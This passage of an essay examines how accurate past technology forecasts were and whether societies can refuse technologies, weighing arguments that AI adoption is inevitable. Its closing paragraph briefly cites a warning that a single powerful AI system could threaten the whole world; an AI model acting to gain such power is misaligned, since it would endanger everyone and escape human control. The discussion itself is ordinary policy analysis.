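| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 for 2000 | Reviewers judged it good and timely | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | The event came close to its date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
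| Mullins | 128 on technology, at least ten years ahead | The event came close to its date | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology, for 2020 | The technology existed, at least as a tested prototype | 76% |

The rates differ mainly because they come from different tests. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any advanced country had a working version, even an experimental one. By that rule, a 1955 forecast that supersonic airliners would exist by 1980 would have been completely correct. They chose this rule because whether an army buys a weapon depends on wars and budgets as well as engineering. Their 76% therefore measures how well forecasters predicted invention, while the three cases are failures to predict adoption. Wise similarly found that predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

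In the two Bryce studies, a forecast succeeded if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of the forecast's span. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The commission's 1962 nuclear forecast would pass this test, but its 1972 forecast would fail. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. Success rates were about the same for forecasts of ten, fifteen and thirty years, but a thirty-year forecast had an easier target because its window was eighteen years wide.

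Both Bryce studies found that events happened earlier than forecast about as often as later, but this doesn't rule out a bias toward optimism. Mullins could compare dates only for the 236 events that had happened, which left out 187 forecasts that had not come true. Some of these, such as a population figure for a given year, could not have come true late. The rest would include any like the FAA's forecast of 500 SSTs, so the comparison omits the most optimistic forecasts.

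Mullins also found that forecasts from numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and forecasts from panels of experts 16%. This comparison is shaky because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, which predicted some things that already existed, and half of the trend forecasts came from a single United Nations report on urban and rural population. More usefully, Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and numerical methods were best at predicting when. In Wise's older sample, technical expertise made little difference.

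Computing and communications seem to be much easier to forecast than other technologies. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in these fields succeeded, against fewer than half in others. Albright suspected that steady improvement in computing was already visible in 1967 and made it easy to forecast. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts were 87% accurate for sensing, computing and communications, and 65% accurate for weapons, armour and vehicles. The economist John Kay thinks electronics was the exception and has misled people into exaggerating how fast everything else changes. Cars, reactors and airliners are all among the technologies that are harder to forecast.

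Choosing between rival technologies is harder still. Alexey Sukharev of the Russian university HSE, commenting on a 2026 study of Japanese expert surveys about transport, suggests that experts' medium-term forecasts are often wrong because they cannot tell which of several similar technologies, such as battery and hydrogen cars, will succeed commercially. Forecasters in 1900 had the same difficulty with three kinds of engine.

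These rates are all rough, because old forecasts are vague and scorers have to interpret them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his own predictions were exactly right, according to Andy Hines's blog, Hinesight. The software engineer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

### The cases that nobody cites

People remember the electric car, the reactor and the supersonic airliner for the failed forecasts about them, so these cases can show how forecasts go wrong but not how often. Estimating how often requires a sample chosen without regard to whether the forecasts came true. The essay *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes one attempt, in which researchers scored the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, science-fiction writers whose fame did not depend on having been right.

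The list of errors has the same weakness, because successful forecasters did some of the same things. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who worked for a chip maker and so had an interest in the result, extended a few years of data on the number of components on a chip and assumed that costs would keep falling. The trend continued for decades, though more slowly than he first expected.

Forecasters have also been far too pessimistic. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collects 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, or about 23% over the decade, and none reached 6% a year. The cost actually fell 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade. The modellers did not mean these figures as predictions, but their models inform climate policy. Many of the models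 assumed a minimum cost for solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below these minimums.

Wind power shows the same pattern. Experts surveyed by Wiser, Rand and colleagues in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what experts had predicted five years earlier. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

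Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and underestimated progress in AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the first 38 questions. The 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier contests. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had put the probability of this at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, though many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which suits such a formula.

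### How well do cost curves work?

Farmer and Lafond tested trend forecasts on a larger scale. They assumed that a technology's cost changes by a steady percentage each year, plus a random shock whose effect lasts. They then put themselves in the position of a forecaster in each past year, estimated the trend from the previous five annual changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error is

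typical error = K × √(t + t²/m),

where K is the usual size of the yearly shock, t is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the trend. The t under the root is the build-up of shocks, and t²/m comes from getting the trend itself slightly wrong. For solar panels K is about 15%. A forecast ten years ahead from ten years of data would typically be out by a factor of about two, when the expected fall is not quite threefold. The real errors were somewhat larger, because good years tend to follow good years, but they grew with time much as the model predicted once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this.

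Farmer and Lafond's test excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 13% a year. It was one of 13 technologies, out of an initial 66, that they dropped for showing no clear improvement. They used the full record to decide what to drop, which a forecaster in 1965 could not have done. For such a forecaster, the hard question was whether reactors would improve at all. About three-quarters of the remaining technologies were chemicals or metals, and none was an aircraft. Farmer and Lafond do report that the results changed little when they varied which data sets they included.

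Way and colleagues tested Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, in a similar way on 50 technologies. They used the actual later production in each forecast, so the test shows how well the law predicts cost when future production is already known. Forecasters in 1972 knew neither the cost of future reactors nor the number that utilities would build. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law and a simple yearly trend usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so the choice between them usually makes little difference.

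In direct comparisons, the curves have predicted costs better than experts have, at least over short periods. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked both kinds of forecast against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, but nearly all the forecasts were too high. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part, the researchers warned against concluding that models always forecast better. The study covered few technologies and forecasts of at most ten years, in a period when policy was pushing down the cost of most of the technologies together.

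### A battery and a reactor under Wright's law

Suppose a battery and a reactor each initially cost $100 for some fixed amount of capacity. The battery's learning rate is 20%, about the rate for lithium-ion cells. The reactor's is either −7% or −17%, the two estimates from the French programme.

| Doublings | Units built, starting from one | Battery, 20% | Reactor, −7% | Reactor, −17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
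| 0 | 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | 4 | $64 | $114 | $137 |
| 4 | 16 | $41 | $131 | $187 |
| 6 | 64 | $26 | $150 | $257 |
| 8 | 256 | $17 | $172 | $351 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $11 | $197 | $481 |

The reactor and the battery began at the same cost, but after ten doublings of cumulative output the reactor costs between 18 and 45 times as much. A forecaster who assumed that experience always cuts costs would have been wrong about the reactor from the second unit onward.

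Early data could have separated the two, but only if they were costs from finished plants. In Farmer and Lafond's figures for American nuclear power, costs rose by an average of 13% a year, with a yearly scatter of 22%. With numbers like those, about five years of such data would be enough to rule out a solar-like fall of 10% a year, by the usual statistical standard, and about ten would establish that costs were rising. Big reactors from the ordering boom began to enter service around 1970, so a careful forecaster might have had a first answer by 1975, just after the last large wave of orders.

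Until then, utilities had mostly contract prices to go on, and the turnkey prices were misleadingly low. The most useful question in 1966 was what the first plants had cost their builders. A battery maker learns the cost of each new batch within weeks, but a reactor builder waits years and may have dozens more reactors on order by then.

### Do small, standard products get cheaper faster?

Technologies built in small units can also go through more doublings of production. The world has built roughly 600 power reactors, a little over nine doublings from the first. A battery factory that has made a thousand cells will have doubled its output ten more times by the time it has made about a million. A million cells is enough for only about 150 of Tesla's first cars, which used nearly 7,000 each.

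Researchers have tried to turn this into a forecasting method for technologies that have no cost record yet. For *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts in 2024 how complex a design was and how much builders had to adapt it to each site, which experts judge better than future costs. They then matched the answers to the learning rates of similar technologies. In tests on past data for wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. Reactors and supersonic airliners would have scored badly on complexity, and American utilities adapted nearly every nuclear plant.

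The Breakthrough Institute argues in *Apples to Apples to Atoms* that comparing the learning rates of solar panels and nuclear plants is misleading, because a panel is only one part of a power supply and what matters is the cost of the electricity. The objection is fair, and Farmer and Lafond accept that the other parts of a solar installation have not become cheaper as fast as the panels. It matters for choosing between the technologies, but the panels' costs still fell far faster than most forecasters expected.

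Small units do not guarantee success either. The lead-acid battery was small, standardized and mass-produced for decades, but it never became good enough to bring back the electric car. South Korea, by contrast, repeated one large reactor design and seems to have cut its costs. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* points out that small energy technologies can spread faster than large central plants, but that their growth is especially hard to project because it depends on many local conditions.

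### Smil's case for scepticism

The environmental scientist Vaclav Smil puts nuclear fission and supersonic flight in the same chapter of his book *Invention and Innovation*, along with the airship, as inventions that looked set to dominate and did not. *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism* (Rao, 2024), a review for Physics World, describes Smil's two other groups. One is inventions that people welcomed and later regretted, such as leaded petrol, and the other is inventions that people are still waiting for, such as Elon Musk's Hyperloop, which would send passengers through a nearly airless tube. That idea is more than two centuries old, and in the nineteenth century people seriously proposed covering the 600 kilometres from London to Edinburgh in minutes.

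Smil argues that promoters treat the awkward parts, such as choosing a route and getting permission to build on it, as secondary, and that rapid progress in some fields hides slow progress in others. Cost data partly support him. Way and colleagues report that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly level after inflation, and that only a select few technologies keep improving. So a promoter who promises steep cost falls for a technology with no record of them will probably be wrong.

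But Smil chose his examples because they disappointed, so they have the same selection problem as the three cases here. His scepticism would also have been a poor guide to solar power after 1980, when costs had long been falling and most modellers expected the decline to stop. Judging a technology a failure is also a forecast, and in 1960 a writer could easily have listed the electric car among inventions that never lived up to their promise.

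### What could a forecaster have known?

In 1900 a forecaster could have known that electric cars had a short range and that petrol cars were quickly getting faster in road races. Edison had already concluded, correctly, that petrol would probably win unless somebody found a better battery. Nobody could have known how long that battery would take, or that petrol engines would soon run smoothly in town traffic. A reasonable forecast would have predicted with some confidence that petrol cars would win on the open road, and left the town market undecided.

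A forecaster in 1955 had much less to work with, since no full-scale American nuclear plant had yet run. Power companies already knew that fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill, so the forecast depended on construction costs that nobody yet knew. Extending 7% growth in electricity use to 2000 would have meant a 21-fold increase, which ought to have raised doubts. The honest forecast was a very wide range, to be narrowed once the costs of the first few plants of similar size were known.

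The forecaster of 1965 was the best placed of the three. Aerodynamicists knew that a supersonic airliner would have far more drag for its weight than an ordinary jet, and the Oklahoma City results made a limit on flights over land likely. That same year the US Air Force ordered a giant transport aircraft with a new type of fan engine that used much less fuel, a sign of what the next subsonic airliners would be like. Even so, Boeing's aircraft looked saleable on the figures of the time, provided that its price didn't rise and oil stayed cheap. The FAA published separate forecasts with and without flights over land, but none for expensive oil or a more expensive aircraft. A forecaster who gave the aircraft's price and the oil price each an even chance of holding, and treated them as independent, would have put the chance of 500 sales at no better than one in four.

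## When can a society turn down a technology, and does that apply to AI?

Anyone forecasting how far a technology will spread has to guess whether people will refuse it. Some writers think people cannot refuse the most useful technologies. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate every job in the economy, argue this about artificial intelligence (AI). Their 2025 paper, *The future of AI is already written*, compares humanity to a stream that will eventually reach the valley floor, whatever barriers people put in its way. They expect AI that replaces workers outright to arrive whatever anyone decides now, so people can only speed it up or wait for others to build it.

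### The argument from substitutes

Americans almost stopped building nuclear reactors. Barnett and colleagues explain this by arguing that a society can easily restrain a technology that has substitutes, meaning other technologies that do nearly the same job at nearly the same cost. A country without reactors can burn coal, oil or gas, or build dams. Barnett and colleagues think a better test of whether a society can turn down a technology is one that does what nothing else can, such as nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are so much more powerful than other bombs that many countries built and kept them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Their general rule is that if a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages to whoever adopts it, efforts to prevent it will fail, though they may delay it.

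They need a separate argument to apply the rule to AI, and they illustrate it with cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still needs a person in the room, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of cleaners. A robot that does the whole job removes this limit, because a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They think the same is true of nearly every job. They conclude that machines that replace workers will outcompete machines that assist them, and that a country that rejects AI will quickly fall far behind.

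The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports the rule. Nobody stopped the bomb from being built, but governments have had some success in limiting who has it and how many there are. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Sweden dropped its programme in the 1960s, South Korea gave up its programme under American pressure, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

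Barnett and colleagues could answer that many of the countries that went without nuclear weapons had a substitute, because the United States had promised to defend them. That is probably true of South Korea and West Germany. But it means that diplomacy can sometimes provide a substitute for a technology that no other technology can replace.

Barnett and colleagues' other examples are weaker. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s. Both policies failed, but they were attempts to keep a technology from people who wanted it, which is different from a society declining to use one itself. Catholic monarchs tried to control printing through licences and censorship, and Barnett and colleagues count this as a failure because Protestantism spread anyway. But it spread in northern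 Europe and never took hold in Spain or Italy, where censorship was strict.

They also argue that societies arrive at the same technologies even without contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency and a professional army, after more than 10,000 years of separation from Europe. Unlike most simultaneous inventors, the two societies had no shared body of knowledge. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, answers that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but built no carts. The Incas had llamas, which carried goods on their backs. So the Aztecs invented the wheel without adopting it, and the question of whether a society can refuse a technology is about adoption.

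### Did Japan give up guns?

Dafoe's theory is about what eventually happens to a society that goes without something useful. Historians of technology often say that a technology opens a door but does not make anyone walk through it. Dafoe replied in his interview with 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". People can choose freely on a small scale, but a way of life needs resources to spread, so it has to compete for them, and it may eventually have to survive an attack.

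This pressure is hard to see up close, because wars are rare and governments try to anticipate them. Dafoe compares this anticipation to aircraft design, where engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they don't discover its flaws in a crash. Similarly, a government may modernise its army because it fears a neighbour, without waiting for a war to expose its weaknesses.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who took power in 1603. In his account, they gathered the country's gunsmiths and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology. This lasted about 200 years. Then in 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and heavy guns and demanded trade. The shogunate fell within 15 years, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. He concludes that Japan could live as it chose only until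 a Western power decided to force a change.

Historians of Japan reject the part about guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) traces the story to a 1979 book in which Noel Perrin, a professor of English, wrote that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637. Japanese historians have since found village records of large numbers of guns. Peasants in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, nearly one for every two households, and 586 in 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200.

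The peasants used the guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. After a large uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back the following year. The shogunate did tightly restrict making and owning guns, while gunsmiths continued to supply it, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a page from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT). *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) describes how the regime used guns in ceremonies to show its power.

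A weaker form of Dafoe's argument still holds. Japan never banned guns, but it mostly stopped improving them, and its smiths went on making matchlocks, which European armies had abandoned by about 1700. This did little harm for two centuries because Japan had no foreign enemy nearby. Perry's visit is an example of competition ending a policy that the country had chosen, though the policy was isolation.

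The correction weakens the case of Dafoe's opponents just as much, because people have often cited Japan as proof that a society can renounce a superior weapon. Enomoto suggests that Perrin's story appealed to readers who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. The records do show restraint in using guns. Lords and peasants kept to an informal agreement not to shoot at each other, and villages decided which members they could trust with a gun.

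Historians also disagree about how much guns changed politics. In *Guns and Government* (2017), which compares Europe and Japan, Stephen Morillo writes that the determinist account is popular partly because it is simple, and that its critics have not agreed on an alternative.

### Could anything prove the rule wrong?

Drago's main objection is that no evidence could count against the Mechanize argument, because its defenders can always say that a technology that spread had a decisive advantage and that one people refused did not. Barnett and colleagues admit, for example, that human cloning looks like a real refusal, but they say its benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive, so the refusal proves little. Drago also notes that they narrow their claim. They first say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order whatever it chooses, but later say this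 only of technologies with overwhelming advantages.

The rule can be tested if someone estimates a technology's advantages without looking at whether people adopted it. AI Impacts, a research group, has come close to doing this in its study of "resisted technological temptations", cases in which people had a strong incentive to use a technology but held back because of harms that would not soon have affected them. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for three of these cases.

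| Technology | What refusing it costs | Who would have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Most countries at once |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Partly utilities, partly everyone who breathes the air |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during Covid-19 | Patients and whole economies, much more than vaccine makers |

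Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts its cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the estimated benefit. Nothing else would cool the planet nearly as cheaply. Yet scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. Opponents say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments, so the refusal sustains itself. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the benefits are decades away. There would be strong evidence against their rule if warming became severe and every large country still chose not to use geoengineering.

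In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. According to AI Impacts, such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for a vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines. The benefits would have come within months, so Barnett and colleagues cannot give the reply they gave for cloning. Competition did push some governments to take a different risk. Russia, for example, approved its vaccine in August 2020 before starting large trials.

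AI Impacts thinks the biggest doubt about its own cases is whether any one company or country would have kept much of the benefit. A vaccine maker would not have earned much more by selling its doses a month earlier, and no country could have kept the benefits of a cooler planet to itself. A technology can be worth trillions to the world without giving anyone in particular a strong reason to adopt it. The Mechanize rule therefore needs another condition, that whoever adopts the technology can keep much of the gain. With that condition, the rule fits all three cases reasonably well and is easier to refute.

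Norms probably mattered a lot too. A drug company that infected volunteers against the regulators' wishes would have lost its standing in medicine, whatever the fine. But norms can weaken quickly. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

The stream metaphor implies that one editor could not have such an effect, but Dafoe allows individuals more influence. He told 80,000 Hours that in crises a great deal depends on the ideas and even the character of the people involved. In September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm and did not pass it on as an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by the usual account, Vasili Arkhipov refused to consent to firing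 a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine under attack.

If either man had decided differently, there might have been a nuclear war, so these are strong examples of contingency. But they concern the effects of an existing technology, and neither man could have prevented his country from having the bomb. Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that AI will come, they could be wrong to treat its consequences as settled.

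### How long could a delay last?

Barnett and colleagues accept that a society can delay a technology, though they say this only delays the inevitable. But many people who want to restrain AI are asking for a delay, so it matters how long one could last.

One limit comes from rivals. If adopting a technology makes an economy grow by an extra fraction g each year, then after t years the adopters will be ahead of a country that held back by a factor of

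(1 + g)^t.

If AI adds 0.5% a year to growth, countries that adopt it will have about 10% more output after 20 years than those that refuse it, a gap some countries might accept. If it adds 10% a year, they will have nearly seven times as much. Germany's closure of its reactors was easier to bear than either gap, because the cost was small and did not compound.

The determinist case about AI depends heavily on g, and nobody knows what it will be. Steam power, electricity and computers all changed military strength, but slowly, and largely by making economies more productive. If AI does the same, a country that waited a few years could probably catch up. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to bring much faster growth than any of those technologies did, and if they are right, a delay of even five years would put a country at a serious disadvantage.

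Cheaper computing also limits a society's ability to turn down AI. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models, first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Dafoe argues more generally that researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to use them, and that once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student can try them. Suppose that training a certain model costs $100 million and the price of computing falls by 30% a year. The same training run would cost about $17 million after five years and less than $3 million after ten. A ban that at first had to restrain only a handful of companies would by then have to restrain thousands of organisations.

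Drago replies that people's decisions have already brought general AI decades closer. OpenAI began as a non-profit with money from donors who expected no return. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when it might have earned more by keeping it secret. Decades seems too many, given how fast computing was getting cheaper anyway, but several years is easy to believe. Spending on AI also pays for better chips, so less spending would probably have slowed the fall in computing prices.

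The AI researcher Jan Kulveit has a more basic objection, which is that the argument assumes humanity will always be as bad at acting together as it is now, when its ability to do so may be growing. The best precedent for such cooperation is probably the 1987 treaty on chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in refrigerators and aerosols that damaged the ozone layer, because every member of the United Nations has since joined it. But chemical companies had replacements within a few years, so the case also fits the argument from substitutes. Nobody has yet shown that countries can cooperate as well without a replacement.

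### Can people create a substitute?

Drago's strongest example is renewable energy. For a long time, solar and wind power cost far more than coal and oil. Some governments and investors saw the harm that burning fossil fuels would do, and paid for the alternatives until they could compete. Solar panels became much cheaper as more were made, so each subsidised order lowered the cost of later ones. Drago says renewables now supply close to half of all electricity, but they produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024. Close to half is roughly their share of generating capacity.

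Barnett and colleagues treat a substitute as something a society either has or lacks, but the history of solar power suggests that a society can sometimes create one on purpose. People who want to limit a technology may therefore do better to make a substitute cheap than to ban the original. Making solar power cheap took about half a century, though, and it has not ended the use of fossil fuels.

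Dafoe is cautious about strategies of this kind, which their supporters call differential technological development. His example of a good candidate is the seat belt, which people could have invented before the car. These strategies require someone to identify two workable paths, when the market would pay well for knowing even one, and to foresee where each leads many inventions ahead. Renewable energy was an easier choice than most because the harm from carbon dioxide was predictable and renewables produce the same electricity as fossil fuels.

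Drago wants the equivalent for AI, systems that help people do their jobs instead of replacing them. He expects these systems to have their own learning curve, because more people want to keep their jobs than there are companies wanting to automate them, and because firms that sell to many individuals get feedback faster than firms that sell to a few large companies. He also thinks the opportunity could disappear, because workers who have lost their wages cannot buy tools. Drago and Mechanize both have commercial interests here. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI for individual users, and the Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

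The comparison with solar power is flawed because AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them usually run on the same underlying models. Subsidies for solar panels did not help coal plants, but an AI assistant that becomes good enough at a task can often do it alone. Agents that carry out whole tasks have also improved greatly since Drago wrote. Money spent on assistants would therefore speed up replacement too, unless developers kept to designs that could not be used to replace workers. Drago suggests one such design, narrow systems that are superhuman at a single kind of problem, like the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

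### Five conditions, three technologies and AI

The arguments so far suggest five conditions that make a technology easier to refuse.

| Condition | Electric car | Nuclear power | Supersonic airliner | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close substitute | Petrol car | Coal, gas and hydropower | Wide-body jets | Human workers, for as long as they cost about the same |
| Rivals gain little by going ahead | Does not apply | Mostly true | True | Few governments believe it |
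| A few decisions can stop it | No | In some countries | Yes | Partly |
| Large, visible sites | No | Yes | Yes, and loud | For training, much less for use |
| Memorable accidents | No | Yes | Only after most orders had gone | Harm is often hard to trace |

The electric car hardly belongs in the table, because no society refused it. Thousands of buyers each preferred a petrol car, and no government or movement tried to stop electric ones. Some people cite it as proof that societies can turn down a promising technology, but it was an ordinary product that lost to a competitor in the market.

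Nuclear power and supersonic flight had good substitutes, and this is where their similarity to AI is weakest. The nearest substitute for an AI system that does a job is the person who does it now. If the system costs about as much as the person, a country can refuse it cheaply, as Italy could refuse reactors and import electricity. If it costs a hundredth as much, or does research that no person could do, refusing it becomes expensive. The similarity therefore weakens as AI improves, and countries that expect to want restraint later would find it cheaper to agree on it early.

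Rivalry between countries looks more alike in supersonic flight and AI than people usually assume. The United States joined the supersonic race largely because of Concorde, and the countries that stayed in it gained little. So governments can feel compelled to race for a technology that turns out to bring little benefit, and their racing is poor evidence of its value. But AI companies already have many paying customers, which no maker of supersonic airliners ever had. AI's military uses also give governments a reason to fear falling behind that they never had with Concorde.

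Having few decision points does not always make a technology easier to refuse. In France, it helped the government build reactors quickly. Frontier AI has similarly few decision points, because a small number of companies train the most capable models and depend on a few makers of advanced chips.

Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes how, in June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled them for every customer, a faster result than opponents of nuclear reactors ever achieved. But the order concerned who could use the models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, less than three weeks later. A government with that much control could use it to slow AI down or to keep the technology for itself.

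Having few developers also makes it more likely that all of them will hold back. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them did would be 73% for three developers and 35% for ten. Real developers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, and one that sees the others stop may be more willing to stop or more tempted to go on. Drago points out that skilled researchers are a bottleneck too. By his account, Meta offered one researcher $1 billion and, after a refusal, $1.5 billion. But the bottleneck is loosening as AI takes over more of the research.

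Training a frontier model takes a data centre, and the largest data centres need about as much power as a big reactor produces. Neighbours can see one going up and object to it, as they did to the reactor at Wyhl, and inspectors could in principle visit it. But an AI company can build elsewhere more easily than a power utility can, because it can serve its customers from another state or country.

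AI Impacts notes that a nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise, but an observer may not be able to tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine. The similarity to nuclear power mostly disappears after training, because anyone with a copy of the model can run it on much less equipment than training required, and if the developer publishes it, copies spread as encryption software did.

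Memorable accidents gave opponents of nuclear power arguments that lasted for decades. AI Impacts cannot tell how much the accidents changed opinion and how much they gave examples to people already opposed. Either way, Three Mile Island could halt American licensing only because an agency already had the power to withhold licences. An AI accident could have the same effect only in a country where developers need a regulator's permission. People would also have to be able to trace the accident to a particular system, and an AI's wrong decision in a hospital or a bank may never come to light.

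Most technologies do more harm the more of them people build, so halving the number of nuclear reactors roughly halves the danger from accidents and waste. Partial refusal is therefore useful, and every refusal of nuclear power has been partial. AI Impacts warns that AI may be different, because a single sufficiently powerful system could threaten the whole world. If so, limiting AI only as successfully as nuclear power has been limited would not be enough.
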